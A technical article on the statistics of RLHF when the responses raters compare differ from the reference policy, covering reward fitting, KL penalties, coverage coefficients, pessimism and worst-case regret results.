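# RLHF when the responses raters compare do not come from the reference policy: sample complexity, coverage and distortion

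## How RLHF learns from comparisons, and the distributions involved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. A developer shows raters pairs of responses to the same prompt and uses their choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. The method became widely known through OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. It remains useful wherever no program can check an answer, such as when a user asks for an engaging story.

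Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, called the reference policy, and a penalty keeps the trained model close to it. The responses that raters compare can come from other sources, and often do. Sometimes this only means that the developer needs more comparisons. In other cases, the trained model stays worse than it could have been no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

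### One prompt, three responses

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and only three responses are possible. Response a is a clear, correct explanation, b is correct but muddled, and c is the false explanation that the sky reflects the sea. Each response x has a utility u(x), its value to the user, with u(a) = 1, u(b) = 0.5 and u(c) = 0.

To collect one comparison, the developer draws two responses independently from a comparison distribution μ and asks a rater which is better. Raters are not perfectly consistent. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about their inconsistency, is that a rater prefers x to y with probability

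P(x preferred to y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Under the logistic function σ, raters choose either response with equal probability when the utilities are equal, and choose the one with higher utility more often as the gap grows. The preference steepness β sets how quickly that probability rises with the gap. With β = 2, raters prefer a to b and b to c 73% of the time each, and a to c 88% of the time.

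The developer sees the choices and never the utilities. Write x_i for the winner of comparison i and y_i for the loser. Maximum likelihood then selects the reward function r that makes the observed choices most probable:

r = argmax Σ_i log σ(r(x_i) − r(y_i)).

With enough comparisons, the fitted reward r approaches βu plus a constant. The data cannot determine the constant, because the likelihood depends only on differences in reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), derives this from the same formula. Setting r(c) = 0 in the example gives limiting rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In real systems, r is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number.

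A policy π is a probability distribution over responses to the prompt. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E_π[r(x)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_x π(x) log(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from it, and the KL weight λ is the penalty per unit of divergence. Developers include the penalty because a policy optimized only for learned reward tends to favor responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

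This maximization has an exact solution. Define π_λ(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/λ)/Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into

λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_λ, so the optimum is π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/λ), which weights each reference probability exponentially by reward. Comparisons cannot identify a constant added to every reward, but such a constant changes only Z and leaves the optimum the same. In practice, training approximates this solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm and may not reach it.

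| Response | Utility u | Fitted reward r | μ | π_ref | π at λ = 1 | π at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.002 |

The reference policy gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.5. At λ = 1, the average reward rises to 1.06, with a KL divergence of 0.30. At λ = 0.25, it rises to 1.94, with a KL divergence of 2.02.

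A developer could instead cap the divergence at a KL budget τ and maximize reward under the cap. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that the two versions are equivalent. The optimal policy for a penalty λ is also optimal for a budget equal to its own divergence. In the example, λ = 1 corresponds to τ = 0.30. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also gives an upper bound on the divergence under a penalty. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective as π_ref, whose KL term is zero, so the optimal policy's divergence is at most its gain in learned reward divided by λ. For λ = 1, the bound is 0.56 and the actual divergence is 0.30.

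Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the closed form for the reward, r(x) = λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) + λ log Z, and substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The Z term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The developer then fits the policy to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning stage.

### Three distributions, and why two of them differ

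The pipeline involves the comparison distribution μ, the reference policy π_ref and the trained policy π. In RLHF with a separate reward model, μ affects the objective and its solution only through the fitted reward r. Fitting r does not involve π_ref, but π_ref then determines where the optimization starts and the penalty for moving away from it.

The mismatch between μ and π_ref is measured by B, a bound on |log(π_ref(x)/μ(x))| over all responses x. In the example, the ratio is largest for response a, which the reference policy produces five times as often as μ does, so B = log 5 ≈ 1.6. When a developer picks the two responses jointly, a single μ no longer describes the data, and a distribution ν over pairs replaces it.

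Human judgements are expensive, so developers reuse them, and μ can then be far from π_ref. HelpSteer3-Preference, an open dataset from NVIDIA (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains human judgements on 40,476 samples. The responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and two different models answered each prompt. The team fitted reward models to these comparisons and used them to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not among the 17. With the best of the reward models, training still raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. The experiment did not test comparisons of Llama's own responses, so it leaves open how much better those would have worked.

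Later work reused the same comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, including about 40,000 from HelpSteer3 and 10,000 from its predecessor. The developers also built additional pairs that set a bad response from a stronger model against a good response from a weaker one. They produced some of the bad responses by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. Such a response may be very unlikely under any reference policy that receives the real prompt.

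Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, was also trained on pairs of deliberately contrasting responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using better models to generate responses at first brought no improvement over the older preference data, probably because both responses in a pair were now too good to differ meaningfully. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), half of the resulting DPO examples paired a response from Qwen 3 32B, labeled as preferred, with one from a much smaller model, and nobody judged these pairs individually. The same paper notes that Tulu 3, another open training recipe, drew its preference data from a pool of 22 models.

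Even a developer who samples only from its own model ends up with some mismatch, because the model changes between rounds of training while the old comparisons stay in the dataset. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says practitioners loosely call preference data "on-policy" when it comes from the current family of models. It recommends such data over public pools of other models' responses, but says the need for it is not well documented.

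Matching μ to π_ref is not obviously the right goal, either. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tried to teach two Llama models to favour particular values, such as traditional over secular ones. In one arm, the candidate responses were independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the two models being trained, so μ and π_ref coincided for that model. After fine-tuning, the models' win rates against the originals stayed close to chance. When the candidates were instead sets of four responses that the same Llama model wrote at once, prompted to "represent diverse values", win rates rose to roughly 70–90%. A GPT-4o-based judge both labelled the data and scored the outcome, so these win rates measure learnability under that judge and are weak evidence about human satisfaction.

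Raters cannot express a preference for a response they never see. Averaged across the models tested, only 15% of sets of four independent samples contained a response with traditional values, against 60% when the model wrote the set jointly. The team used joint generation for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three jointly written responses and one default Llama response, so ν applies to this dataset.

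*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as a design problem. One quantity, which depends on the sampled pairs, governs both the upper and lower bounds on how far RLHF ends up from the optimum. The ideal pairs depend on the unknown target policy, so the paper proposes using the reference policy's parameters as a stand-in. The reference policy then informs which pairs to collect, but the pairs don't have to be sampled from it.

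### Coverage and the change of measure

A reward model is normally accurate where it had data, but training depends on its accuracy on the responses that a policy produces. Coverage relates accuracy on the data to accuracy on those responses.

Let r_true be the true reward (βu in the example) and let e(x) = r(x) − r_true(x) be the reward model's error on response x, after choosing the constants so that the two reward functions line up. The error in a policy's expected reward is an average over π. Multiplying and dividing by μ turns it into an average over the comparison distribution:

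E_π[e] = Σ_x π(x)e(x) = Σ_x μ(x)·(π(x)/μ(x))·e(x) = E_μ[(π/μ)·e].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the root mean squares. Therefore

|E_π[e]| ≤ √(C_μ(π) · E_μ[e²]), where C_μ(π) = E_μ[(π/μ)²].

The number C_μ(π) is the coverage coefficient of π. It equals 1 when π and μ are the same and grows as π concentrates on responses that are rare under μ, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. If π can produce a response that μ never does, the coefficient is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee.

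The same quantity appears in different forms across papers. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses the expected density ratio under the target policy, E_π[π/μ], which equals C_μ(π). *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves the inequality with the square root of the coefficient used here, and writes π_ref for the policy that generated the reward data, which is μ here. It also allows the prompts to shift, in which case its coefficient is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses. Both factors can apply when a developer reuses old comparisons on new kinds of prompt.

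In the sky example, the coverage coefficient is 6.3 for the λ = 1 policy and 45 for the λ = 0.25 policy. Suppose a reward model is exact on b and c and wrong by 0.5 on a. Since μ produces a only 2% of the time, the mean squared error under μ is only 0.005, or 0.07 as a root mean square. Yet the model's estimate of the expected reward of the λ = 0.25 policy is off by 0.47, because that policy almost always answers with a. The bound from the inequality is also 0.47, so it is tight here. In general, the bound can exceed the actual error, since errors on different responses may cancel.

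If μ had equalled π_ref, the two coefficients would have been 1.8 and 9.0. The KL penalty helps by keeping π near π_ref, but the data came from μ, and the mismatch between μ and π_ref can multiply the coefficient by up to e^B, which is 5 here. Combining this with the closed form gives C_μ(π) ≤ exp(B + R/λ), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest fitted reward. This bound is usually far above the actual coefficient (37 for the policy whose coefficient is 6.3), but it shows that the effects of a weaker penalty and a larger mismatch multiply.

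### Suboptimality and distortion

Suboptimality is the difference in true reward between the best policy and the trained one. Let π_best have the highest expected true reward of all policies within a KL budget, and let π have the highest expected learned reward within the same budget. By construction π_best cannot beat π on learned reward, so any advantage it has on true reward must come from errors in r:

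E_π_best[r_true] − E_π[r_true] ≤ |E_π_best[e]| + |E_π[e]| ≤ (√C_μ(π_best) + √C_μ(π)) · √E_μ[e²].

The coverage coefficient for π_best depends on the problem and on μ. The coefficient for π also depends on the reward model's errors, because optimization shifts probability towards responses that the model overrates. Those may be the responses that raters seldom compared. Pessimism, which means choosing a policy by a lower confidence bound on its reward, removes the dependence on the coefficient for π.

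Suboptimality presupposes a single true reward. Users disagree, however, and Gölz and colleagues therefore judge a method by average utility. Each user in their model has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes Bradley–Terry choices from them, while the developer fits one reward function to everybody's comparisons together. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio

(highest average utility of any policy within the KL budget) / (average utility of the policy that the method returns),

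where the worst case runs over populations of users, reference policies and budgets. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best allowed policy, and a distortion of 3 that for some population users get a third of the average utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues let the number of comparisons go to infinity before they take the ratio, so distortion contains no sampling noise at all. How large it must be, for RLHF and for any other method, depends on the preference steepness β.

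### Errors that more comparisons remove, and errors that remain

If one Bradley–Terry model describes all raters, the reward model can represent the true rewards, and μ gives every response some probability, then the fitted rewards converge to the true ones whatever μ is. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. Mismatch still increases the number of comparisons needed. With the μ of the example, only about 390 of 10,000 comparisons compare a with another response, which leaves a standard error of about 0.13 on its reward. A million comparisons would reduce this to about 0.013.

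More data does not help when the reward model is too simple to fit the true reward. If r must be linear in certain features of a response and the true reward is not, the best linear fit will be wrong even with unlimited comparisons. Liu and colleagues report that recent theory splits the suboptimality of both RLHF and DPO into a representation error, which comes from the model class, and a statistical error, which comes from the finite sample.

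Disagreement among users can produce the same effect even when the reward model can give every response any score. The average of many users' logistic curves is not in general a logistic curve, so no single set of rewards may reproduce all the observed win rates. Maximum likelihood then fits the pairs that raters see often more closely than the rare ones. The fitted rewards therefore depend on μ even with infinite data, and if π_ref confines a policy to rarely compared responses, that policy is optimized against the scores that fit worst.

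Cleaning the data does not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues kept the three most consistent annotations of each sample and discarded the sample if those three differed by more than two points on the rating scale. This is a reasonable guard against careless raters and unclear tasks, but it also removes some of the real disagreement among the people who will use the model.

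## Rarely compared responses and the failure of plain reward maximization

Even if all raters share one true reward and the reward model can represent it exactly, RLHF can produce a bad policy. The fitted rewards may be accurate on the pairs raters compared, while the response with the highest fitted reward is one they rarely saw. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows when this happens, how a more cautious method avoids it, and how much error is unavoidable.

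### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Zhu and colleagues describe each response x by a vector φ(x) of d features known to the developer. For a language model, these could be the inputs to its last layer. The true reward is linear in the features, r_true(x) = θ_true·φ(x), where the weights θ_true already include the preference steepness β. The developer estimates the weights from n comparisons by maximum likelihood.

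Let z_i = φ(x_i) − φ(y_i) be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, and let Δ be the error in the estimated weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((1/n) Σ_i (z_i·Δ)²) ≤ (C/γ)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n), where γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)).

C is a universal constant, and R is the largest reward difference that the model class allows between two responses. (The published lemma has R/2 in the exponents, but the proof gives R.) The bound assumes that the comparisons vary in every direction in which the weights could differ. When they don't, Zhu and colleagues add a small regularization term.

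Since z_i·Δ is the error in the predicted reward difference for pair i, the left side is the root mean square error over the pairs that raters compared. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, and quadrupling the number of features roughly doubles it. But if Δ is at right angles to every z_i, the left side is zero no matter how wrong the weights are. For a new pair with feature difference z, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

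|z·Δ| ≤ √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) · √((1/n) Σ_i (z_i·Δ)²), where Σ = (1/n) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ.

The first factor measures coverage in terms of features. It is small if the responses in many comparisons differed along z, and it grows without limit as such comparisons become rarer. Unlike a density ratio, it can be small for a response that no rater saw, if other comparisons tested the same features. A small value for such a response is only as trustworthy as the assumption that the reward is linear in the features.

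For nonlinear reward models, Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a term that does not shrink as n grows. This may be a weakness of the proof, since the true reward still minimizes the expected loss. They also analyse rankings of several responses, such as those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT and split into pairs. Fitting the reward model to pairs works, but fitting it to the full rankings is more efficient in large samples. Neither approach helps with features that never differ between the ranked responses.

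### Why a large reward range can be expensive

The factor 1/γ grows like e^R because lopsided choices carry little information. If raters almost always prefer x to y, the developer learns that the reward gap is large but not how large. For a pair with reward gap t, each comparison contributes information σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so the standard error of the estimated gap after k comparisons is about 1/√(k·σ(t)(1 − σ(t))).

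| Reward gap t | Share preferring the better response | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

The theoretical bound implies that the number of comparisons grows like e^(2R), which is worse than the e^t growth in the last column of this table. At least part of the exponential factor probably comes from the proof technique, because the proof combines the lowest possible information with the highest possible noise, while lopsided pairs have little information and little noise.

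The rest can be real, depending on which responses raters compare. Suppose x has reward 10, y has reward 9, and raters only ever compare them with a third response that has reward 0. In 100,000 comparisons each, x loses about 5 times and y about 12 times, which is barely enough to tell them apart. If raters compared x and y directly, they would prefer x 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would be enough to show that x is better. Datasets that pair a strong model's response with a much weaker one's, as Olmo 3's did, could have this problem if raters rarely see two strong responses together. Some algorithms that collect new comparisons during training avoid the exponential factor.

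### How maximization selects overestimated responses

A response with probability μ(x) appears in about 2nμ(x) of the n comparisons, because each comparison draws two responses. If raters split almost evenly, the standard error of its estimated log-odds against its competitors is about 2/√k after k comparisons, as in the table's first row.

Suppose μ puts 98% of its probability on one good response and spreads the other 2% equally over 100 responses whose true reward is 0.5 lower. With n = 50,000, each of the 100 gets about 20 comparisons, nearly all against the good response, so the standard error of its fitted reward is about 0.45. On average, such a response wins 7 or 8 of the 20. The one with the most wins typically has 13, which puts its fitted reward log(13/7) ≈ 0.62 above that of the good response. A developer who maximizes fitted reward would therefore choose a response whose true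 reward is 0.5 lower than the good one's.

The failure comes from picking the highest of 100 noisy estimates, none of which is unusually inaccurate for its sample size. With 250,000 comparisons, each rare response would be in about 100 of them, and the most overestimated one would still look roughly as good as the good response.

A KL penalty limits the damage if the reference policy also rarely produces these responses, but it may not if the reference policy often produces them. Suppose π_ref produces the good response half the time and the 100 worse responses the other half, so B = log 25 ≈ 3.2. With n = 50,000 again and λ = 0.25, optimizing the true reward would cut the share of the worse responses from 50% to 12%. Optimizing the fitted reward only cuts it to about 40%, and most of that 40% goes to the about nine responses that happened to win more than half of their comparisons.

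### A greedy policy that keeps failing

Enough data fixes the problem in that example, but Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest fitted reward, fails even when the number of comparisons n is arbitrarily large. There are four responses, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The developer has n − 1 comparisons of x₁ with x₂ and one of x₂ with x₃.

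That single comparison is the only evidence about the first weight. x₃ is the better response, but the rater prefers x₂ with probability σ(−1) ≈ 27%. If that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the bound on the weight vector's norm allows, because every increase makes the observed choice more probable. The table shows this outcome for n = 10,000, assuming the second weight is estimated exactly. The last column subtracts two standard errors from each estimated reward, with rewards measured relative to x₃.

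| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Fitted reward minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −2.5 |
| x₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −2.6 |
| x₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The greedy policy picks x₁ and loses 1.0 relative to x₄, the best response. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1, and a direct calculation gives about 0.27 for large n. The root mean square error over the compared pairs is only 0.024, because the badly fitted pair makes up one in 10,000 comparisons. The guarantee for maximum likelihood therefore holds even though the policy is bad.

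In a simulation of this construction, repeated 100 times at each dataset size, increasing the number of comparisons from 10 to 500 reduced the weight error measured on the compared pairs but did not improve the greedy policy. This confirms the calculation but does not establish how often real datasets resemble the construction.

The construction depends on x₂ and x₃ being compared only once, whatever n is. If a fixed 1% of comparisons went to that pair, the weights would converge and the greedy policy would succeed. The theorem therefore shows that a large n by itself guarantees nothing for the greedy policy, even if the data cover the best response well. It does not show that maximum likelihood keeps failing on a fixed source of data as n grows. Such rare comparisons may be more realistic than they seem, because a language model can produce so many different responses that some kinds will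 have only a comparison or two at any realistic n.

### Pessimism and coverage of one policy

The last column of the table points to x₄. Pessimism generalizes this. Zhu and colleagues consider every weight vector whose distance from the estimate, measured on the compared pairs, is within the maximum likelihood bound. They score each policy by the worst of these weight vectors:

J_low(π) = θ̂·z_π − w·√(z_πᵀΣ⁻¹z_π), where z_π = E_π[φ(x)] − v.

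Here θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, w is the bound, and the expectation also averages over prompts. The pessimistic policy maximizes J_low.

The reference vector v is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Without it, a response can receive a very large penalty simply because the overall reward level is unknown, even when its reward relative to every other response is well known. Subtracting v removes this spurious uncertainty without changing which policy has the highest fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data. The table uses that of x₃.

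In the example with 100 rare responses, subtracting two standard errors lowers the luckiest one's estimated reward from 0.62 to about −0.27, below that of the good response. The chance that one of the 100 wins 15 or more of its comparisons and still looks better is about 8%. The theoretical penalty is larger, since w grows with the number of features and the required confidence.

Let J(π) be the true expected reward, measured relative to v, π_best the best policy, and π_pess the pessimistic one. The guarantee comes from splitting the loss into three parts:

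J(π_best) − J(π_pess) = [J(π_best) − J_low(π_best)] + [J_low(π_best) − J_low(π_pess)] + [J_low(π_pess) − J(π_pess)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π_pess maximizes J_low. The third is at most zero whenever the true weights are among those considered, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Only the first bracket remains, and it involves only the best policy. Hence

J(π_best) − J(π_pess) ≤ 2w·√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), with z = z_π for π = π_best.

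This guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, since it no longer depends on how well the data cover the trained policy. In the four-response problem, the coverage factor for x₄ is close to 1 even though x₄ appears in no comparison. Its features differ from x₃'s exactly as x₁'s differ from x₂'s, so the thousands of comparisons between x₁ and x₂ also give an accurate estimate of the reward difference between x₄ and x₃.

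The same argument works with any other policy in place of π_best, so even if the data cover the best policy poorly, the developer still gets a policy nearly as good as the best well-covered one.

Pessimism can reject a rare response that is actually the best. In the sky-color example, μ produces the clear explanation 2% of the time, so 100 comparisons would include it only about four times. The standard error of its estimated reward would be at least 1, and subtracting two standard errors would typically leave it below the muddled explanation, so the developer would train the model to give the muddled one. With 10,000 comparisons, the penalty would be small enough that the clear explanation would score higher.

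### How much of the loss is unavoidable

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Their proof uses a problem with d/3 prompts and three responses per prompt. On each prompt, the first response is either better or worse than the second by a small margin m. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first response, where Λ is an upper bound on the best policy's coverage factor √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

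That leaves about 6n/(dΛ²) informative comparisons per prompt. Detecting a margin of m takes on the order of 1/m² comparisons, so any margin up to about Λ√(d/n) can go undetected. When margins are about this size, every method picks the wrong response on a substantial share of prompts and loses on the order of Λ√(d/n) on average. The pessimistic guarantee depends on Λ, d and n in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues call pessimism optimal up to constant factors, but one of those factors, 1/γ, grows exponentially with the reward range. Their lower bound uses a problem where rewards are small and raters choose almost evenly, so it does not show whether that exponential dependence is necessary.

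Nobody can compute J_low exactly when the reward model is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT serves a similar purpose, because it keeps the policy within the range of the data. This is a good argument if raters compared samples from the reference policy. If the samples came from a different distribution μ, the penalty discourages responses that are rare under π_ref, but the reward estimates are uncertain for responses that are rare under μ. The form of the penalty also matters, because a chi-squared penalty punishes high density ratios more heavily than KL does. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers greedy policies and not the fine-tuning that developers do in practice.

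### Tasks with several steps

In some tasks a model makes a series of decisions, and raters compare complete records of those decisions, called trajectories. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended pessimism to such tasks and to general classes of reward models. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among those functions, measured relative to a reference distribution of trajectories. If that reference is one of the two distributions that generated the data, the chosen policy does at least as well as that distribution, with high probability.

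The error is at most proportional to √(C_tr/n), multiplied by a term for the complexity of the reward class and the same kind of exponential factor in the reward range. C_tr is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. For algorithms that observe a reward at every step, the bound can usually use C_st instead, which is the largest such ratio for a single state and action. Zhan and colleagues construct tasks with H steps in which C_tr = C_st^H, so if C_st is 2, C_tr is about a million over 20 steps.

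They also prove that coverage of single steps is not enough, even if the true reward is a sum of rewards for each step. Suppose a text has two paragraphs, each formal or casual, but every text in the data uses one style throughout. Half of the texts are formal and half are casual, so C_st is at most 2. If raters are indifferent between the two kinds of text, the formal style may help in the first paragraph and hurt equally in the second, or the reverse. More comparisons of such texts cannot show which is true, so a developer who wants the best combination has to guess. In a separate lower bound, the unavoidable loss grows with √((C_tr − 1)/n), which nearly matches FREEHAND's guarantee for large n.

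The two coefficients differ little for a language model that writes a single response. The state at each step is normally all the text so far, so covering the last step also covers the whole trajectory. The distinction matters more when the state leaves out the history, such as when a robot's state is only its current position.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* gives a newer, more favorable result. Its pessimistic algorithm for data with one noisy score per trajectory has error proportional to H²√(C_sa/n), where C_sa appears to be a coefficient for single states and actions, and the paper extends the result to comparisons. If both proofs are correct, the newer one must rely on an assumption that excludes Zhan and colleagues' hard cases. It might assume, for example, that the steps vary independently in the data. A developer who had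 also collected texts with mixed styles could then separate the effects of the two paragraphs.

Raters can also compare single actions instead of trajectories. Zhan and colleagues assume that raters then judge each action by how well things would go if the best policy took over afterwards. The exponential factor then depends on how much one action can matter, which may be far less than the range of total reward. If the best action usually wins by a clear margin, even a greedy policy works under partial coverage, provided the developer includes every available action in the comparisons. But raters must know how the best policy would continue, which is a demanding requirement.

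FREEHAND's worst-case search is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues propose an approximation that alternates between improving the policy and lowering its reward under a plausible reward model. *Toward Conservative Planning from Preferences in Offline Reinforcement Learning* offers a tractable alternative that improves on an arbitrary reference policy. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) ask for new comparisons of trajectories simulated in a learned model of the environment. They choose these comparisons optimistically to learn about promising policies, but remain pessimistic where the original data are sparse. The number of samples they need still depends on how well the original data cover the best policy.

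### Coverage in DPO and related methods

DPO has no separate reward model, so a developer cannot apply a lower confidence bound to one. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses DPO and several variants as methods that minimize a loss on a fixed dataset. It compares the learned policy with the policy that minimizes the expected loss on every pair of responses. For DPO with Bradley–Terry raters, the latter policy is the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem.

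Their bound on the divergence from this benchmark requires the data to cover the benchmark policy but does not require explicit pessimism. This is consistent with the four-response example because Agarwal and colleagues assume that the log-probabilities of all policies are bounded, so the benchmark gives every response some probability. Data that cover such a benchmark must therefore provide some information about the responses that a greedy policy might wrongly select.

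The bound also improves with the curvature of the loss, so lopsided choices are a problem here too. DPO's logistic loss becomes nearly flat when the policy strongly favors one response, whereas the squared loss in a variant called IPO has the same curvature everywhere. In a small summarization experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO outperformed DPO, as their theory predicted. Leaving the reference policy's probabilities out of the loss made the results slightly but consistently worse. The squared loss fits reward differences to the choice probabilities instead of their log-odds, so the difference between 99% and 99.99% hardly affects the fit, but it does not extract more information from the same choices.

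## Reward models with small average error and policies with large losses

Staying near π_ref may not keep a policy away from the reward model's errors, even when raters compared samples from π_ref itself, so the KL penalty may not be a good substitute for pessimism.

Suppose the responses raters compare did come from π_ref, and π_ref gives one response a probability of 0.0001. All responses have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores every other response correctly but overestimates this one by 1, so its mean absolute error under π_ref is 0.0001. With λ = 0.1, the closed form multiplies the response's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. Its weight rises from 0.0001 to 2.2 while the others keep a combined weight of about 1, giving it about 69% of the probability. The policy's KL divergence from π_ref is 5.7, so the KL penalty is 0.57, which is less than the 0.69 the policy gains in fitted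 reward.

This is harmless if the response really is as good as the others. But suppose its true reward is −5 and the reward model overestimates it by 6. The fitted rewards and the trained policy are unchanged, yet the average true reward falls to −3.4, even though the mean error is still only 0.0006.

The penalty does limit the effect of smaller errors. If the fitted reward were 0.5 instead of 1, the response would get only 1.5% of the probability. In general, a response with a small reference probability p gets half the probability once its fitted reward exceeds the others' by about λ·log(1/p), which is 0.92 here. A single long response from a language model usually has a far smaller p and would need a larger gap. But the same calculation applies to any group of responses that the reward model overestimates equally, such as answers in a rare language, with p as the group's total reference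 probability.

### When a small error guarantees a small loss

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask which data distributions prevent a reward model with small average error from producing a policy with a large loss. They measure loss as regret, the policy's suboptimality divided by the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. For a given ε and L, a distribution is safe if every reward model with mean absolute error of at most ε times the reward range leads to regret below L.

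The sky-color example is small enough to find all the safe distributions by hand. With L = 0.5 and no KL penalty, the policy must not settle on b or c. To make b look as good as a, a reward model must underrate a by 0.5, overrate b by 0.5, or do some of both. The first gives a mean error of 0.5μ(a) and the second 0.5μ(b). To make c look best, it could overrate c by 1, which gives a mean error of μ(c). Other combinations of errors add no conditions, so μ is safe exactly when μ(a) and μ(b) exceed 2ε and μ(c) exceeds ε.

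| Comparison distribution | a | b | c | Safe for mean errors below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ from the example | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Same as π_ref | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Safest possible | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Sampling from π_ref would allow an error five times as large, but the safest distribution is neither μ nor π_ref. Fluri and colleagues prove that, without regularization, linear inequalities like these always describe the safe distributions. The coefficients of these inequalities depend on the true reward, so a developer could not compute them for a real task.

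Any distribution that gives every response some probability is safe if ε is small enough. For a single prompt, Fluri and colleagues prove that ε < L·min μ(x)/√2 is sufficient, and they show that this condition is tight up to the factor √2. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and L is 0.1, the condition requires a mean error below 0.00000007 of the reward range, which could not be confirmed with a test set of realistic size.

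If ε is fixed instead, μ is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the responses it uses have total probability below ε under μ. A reward model can then give those responses the top score and score everything else correctly. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data might contain harmful answers in ordinary prose but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

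For some tasks, a small average error doesn't rule out a large regret, whatever distribution μ the rated responses come from. Suppose at least 1/ε policies each have a regret of L or more, and no two of them share a response. The probabilities of their responses under μ add up to at most 1, so at least one policy uses responses with a total probability of ε or less. With ε = 0.01, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer are enough for this to happen, whatever responses raters see. Matching μ to π_ref cannot solve this problem, but reducing the error can.

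These are worst-case results. A single adversarial reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, and the theorems do not show how likely training is to produce one. For example, a network that has learned to give harmful answers low scores in fifty languages will probably also give them low scores in another. Fluri and colleagues describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

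### How far regularization helps

With a KL penalty or another regularizer centered on π_ref, a distribution that gives every response some probability still becomes safe for a small enough ε. But this guarantees only that the trained policy has less regret than π_ref, and only if π_ref is not already optimal for the regularized objective. Other distributions remain unsafe, because a reward model with error below ε can still lead to a regret of L if the responses of a worst possible policy are rare enough in the data. These responses must be rarer than without the regularizer, by a factor that depends on λ.

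These theorems allow any relation between μ and π_ref. The worrying case is a bad response that is rare under μ but common under π_ref, because a reward mistake on it adds little to the average error and the penalty does little to discourage the policy from producing it.

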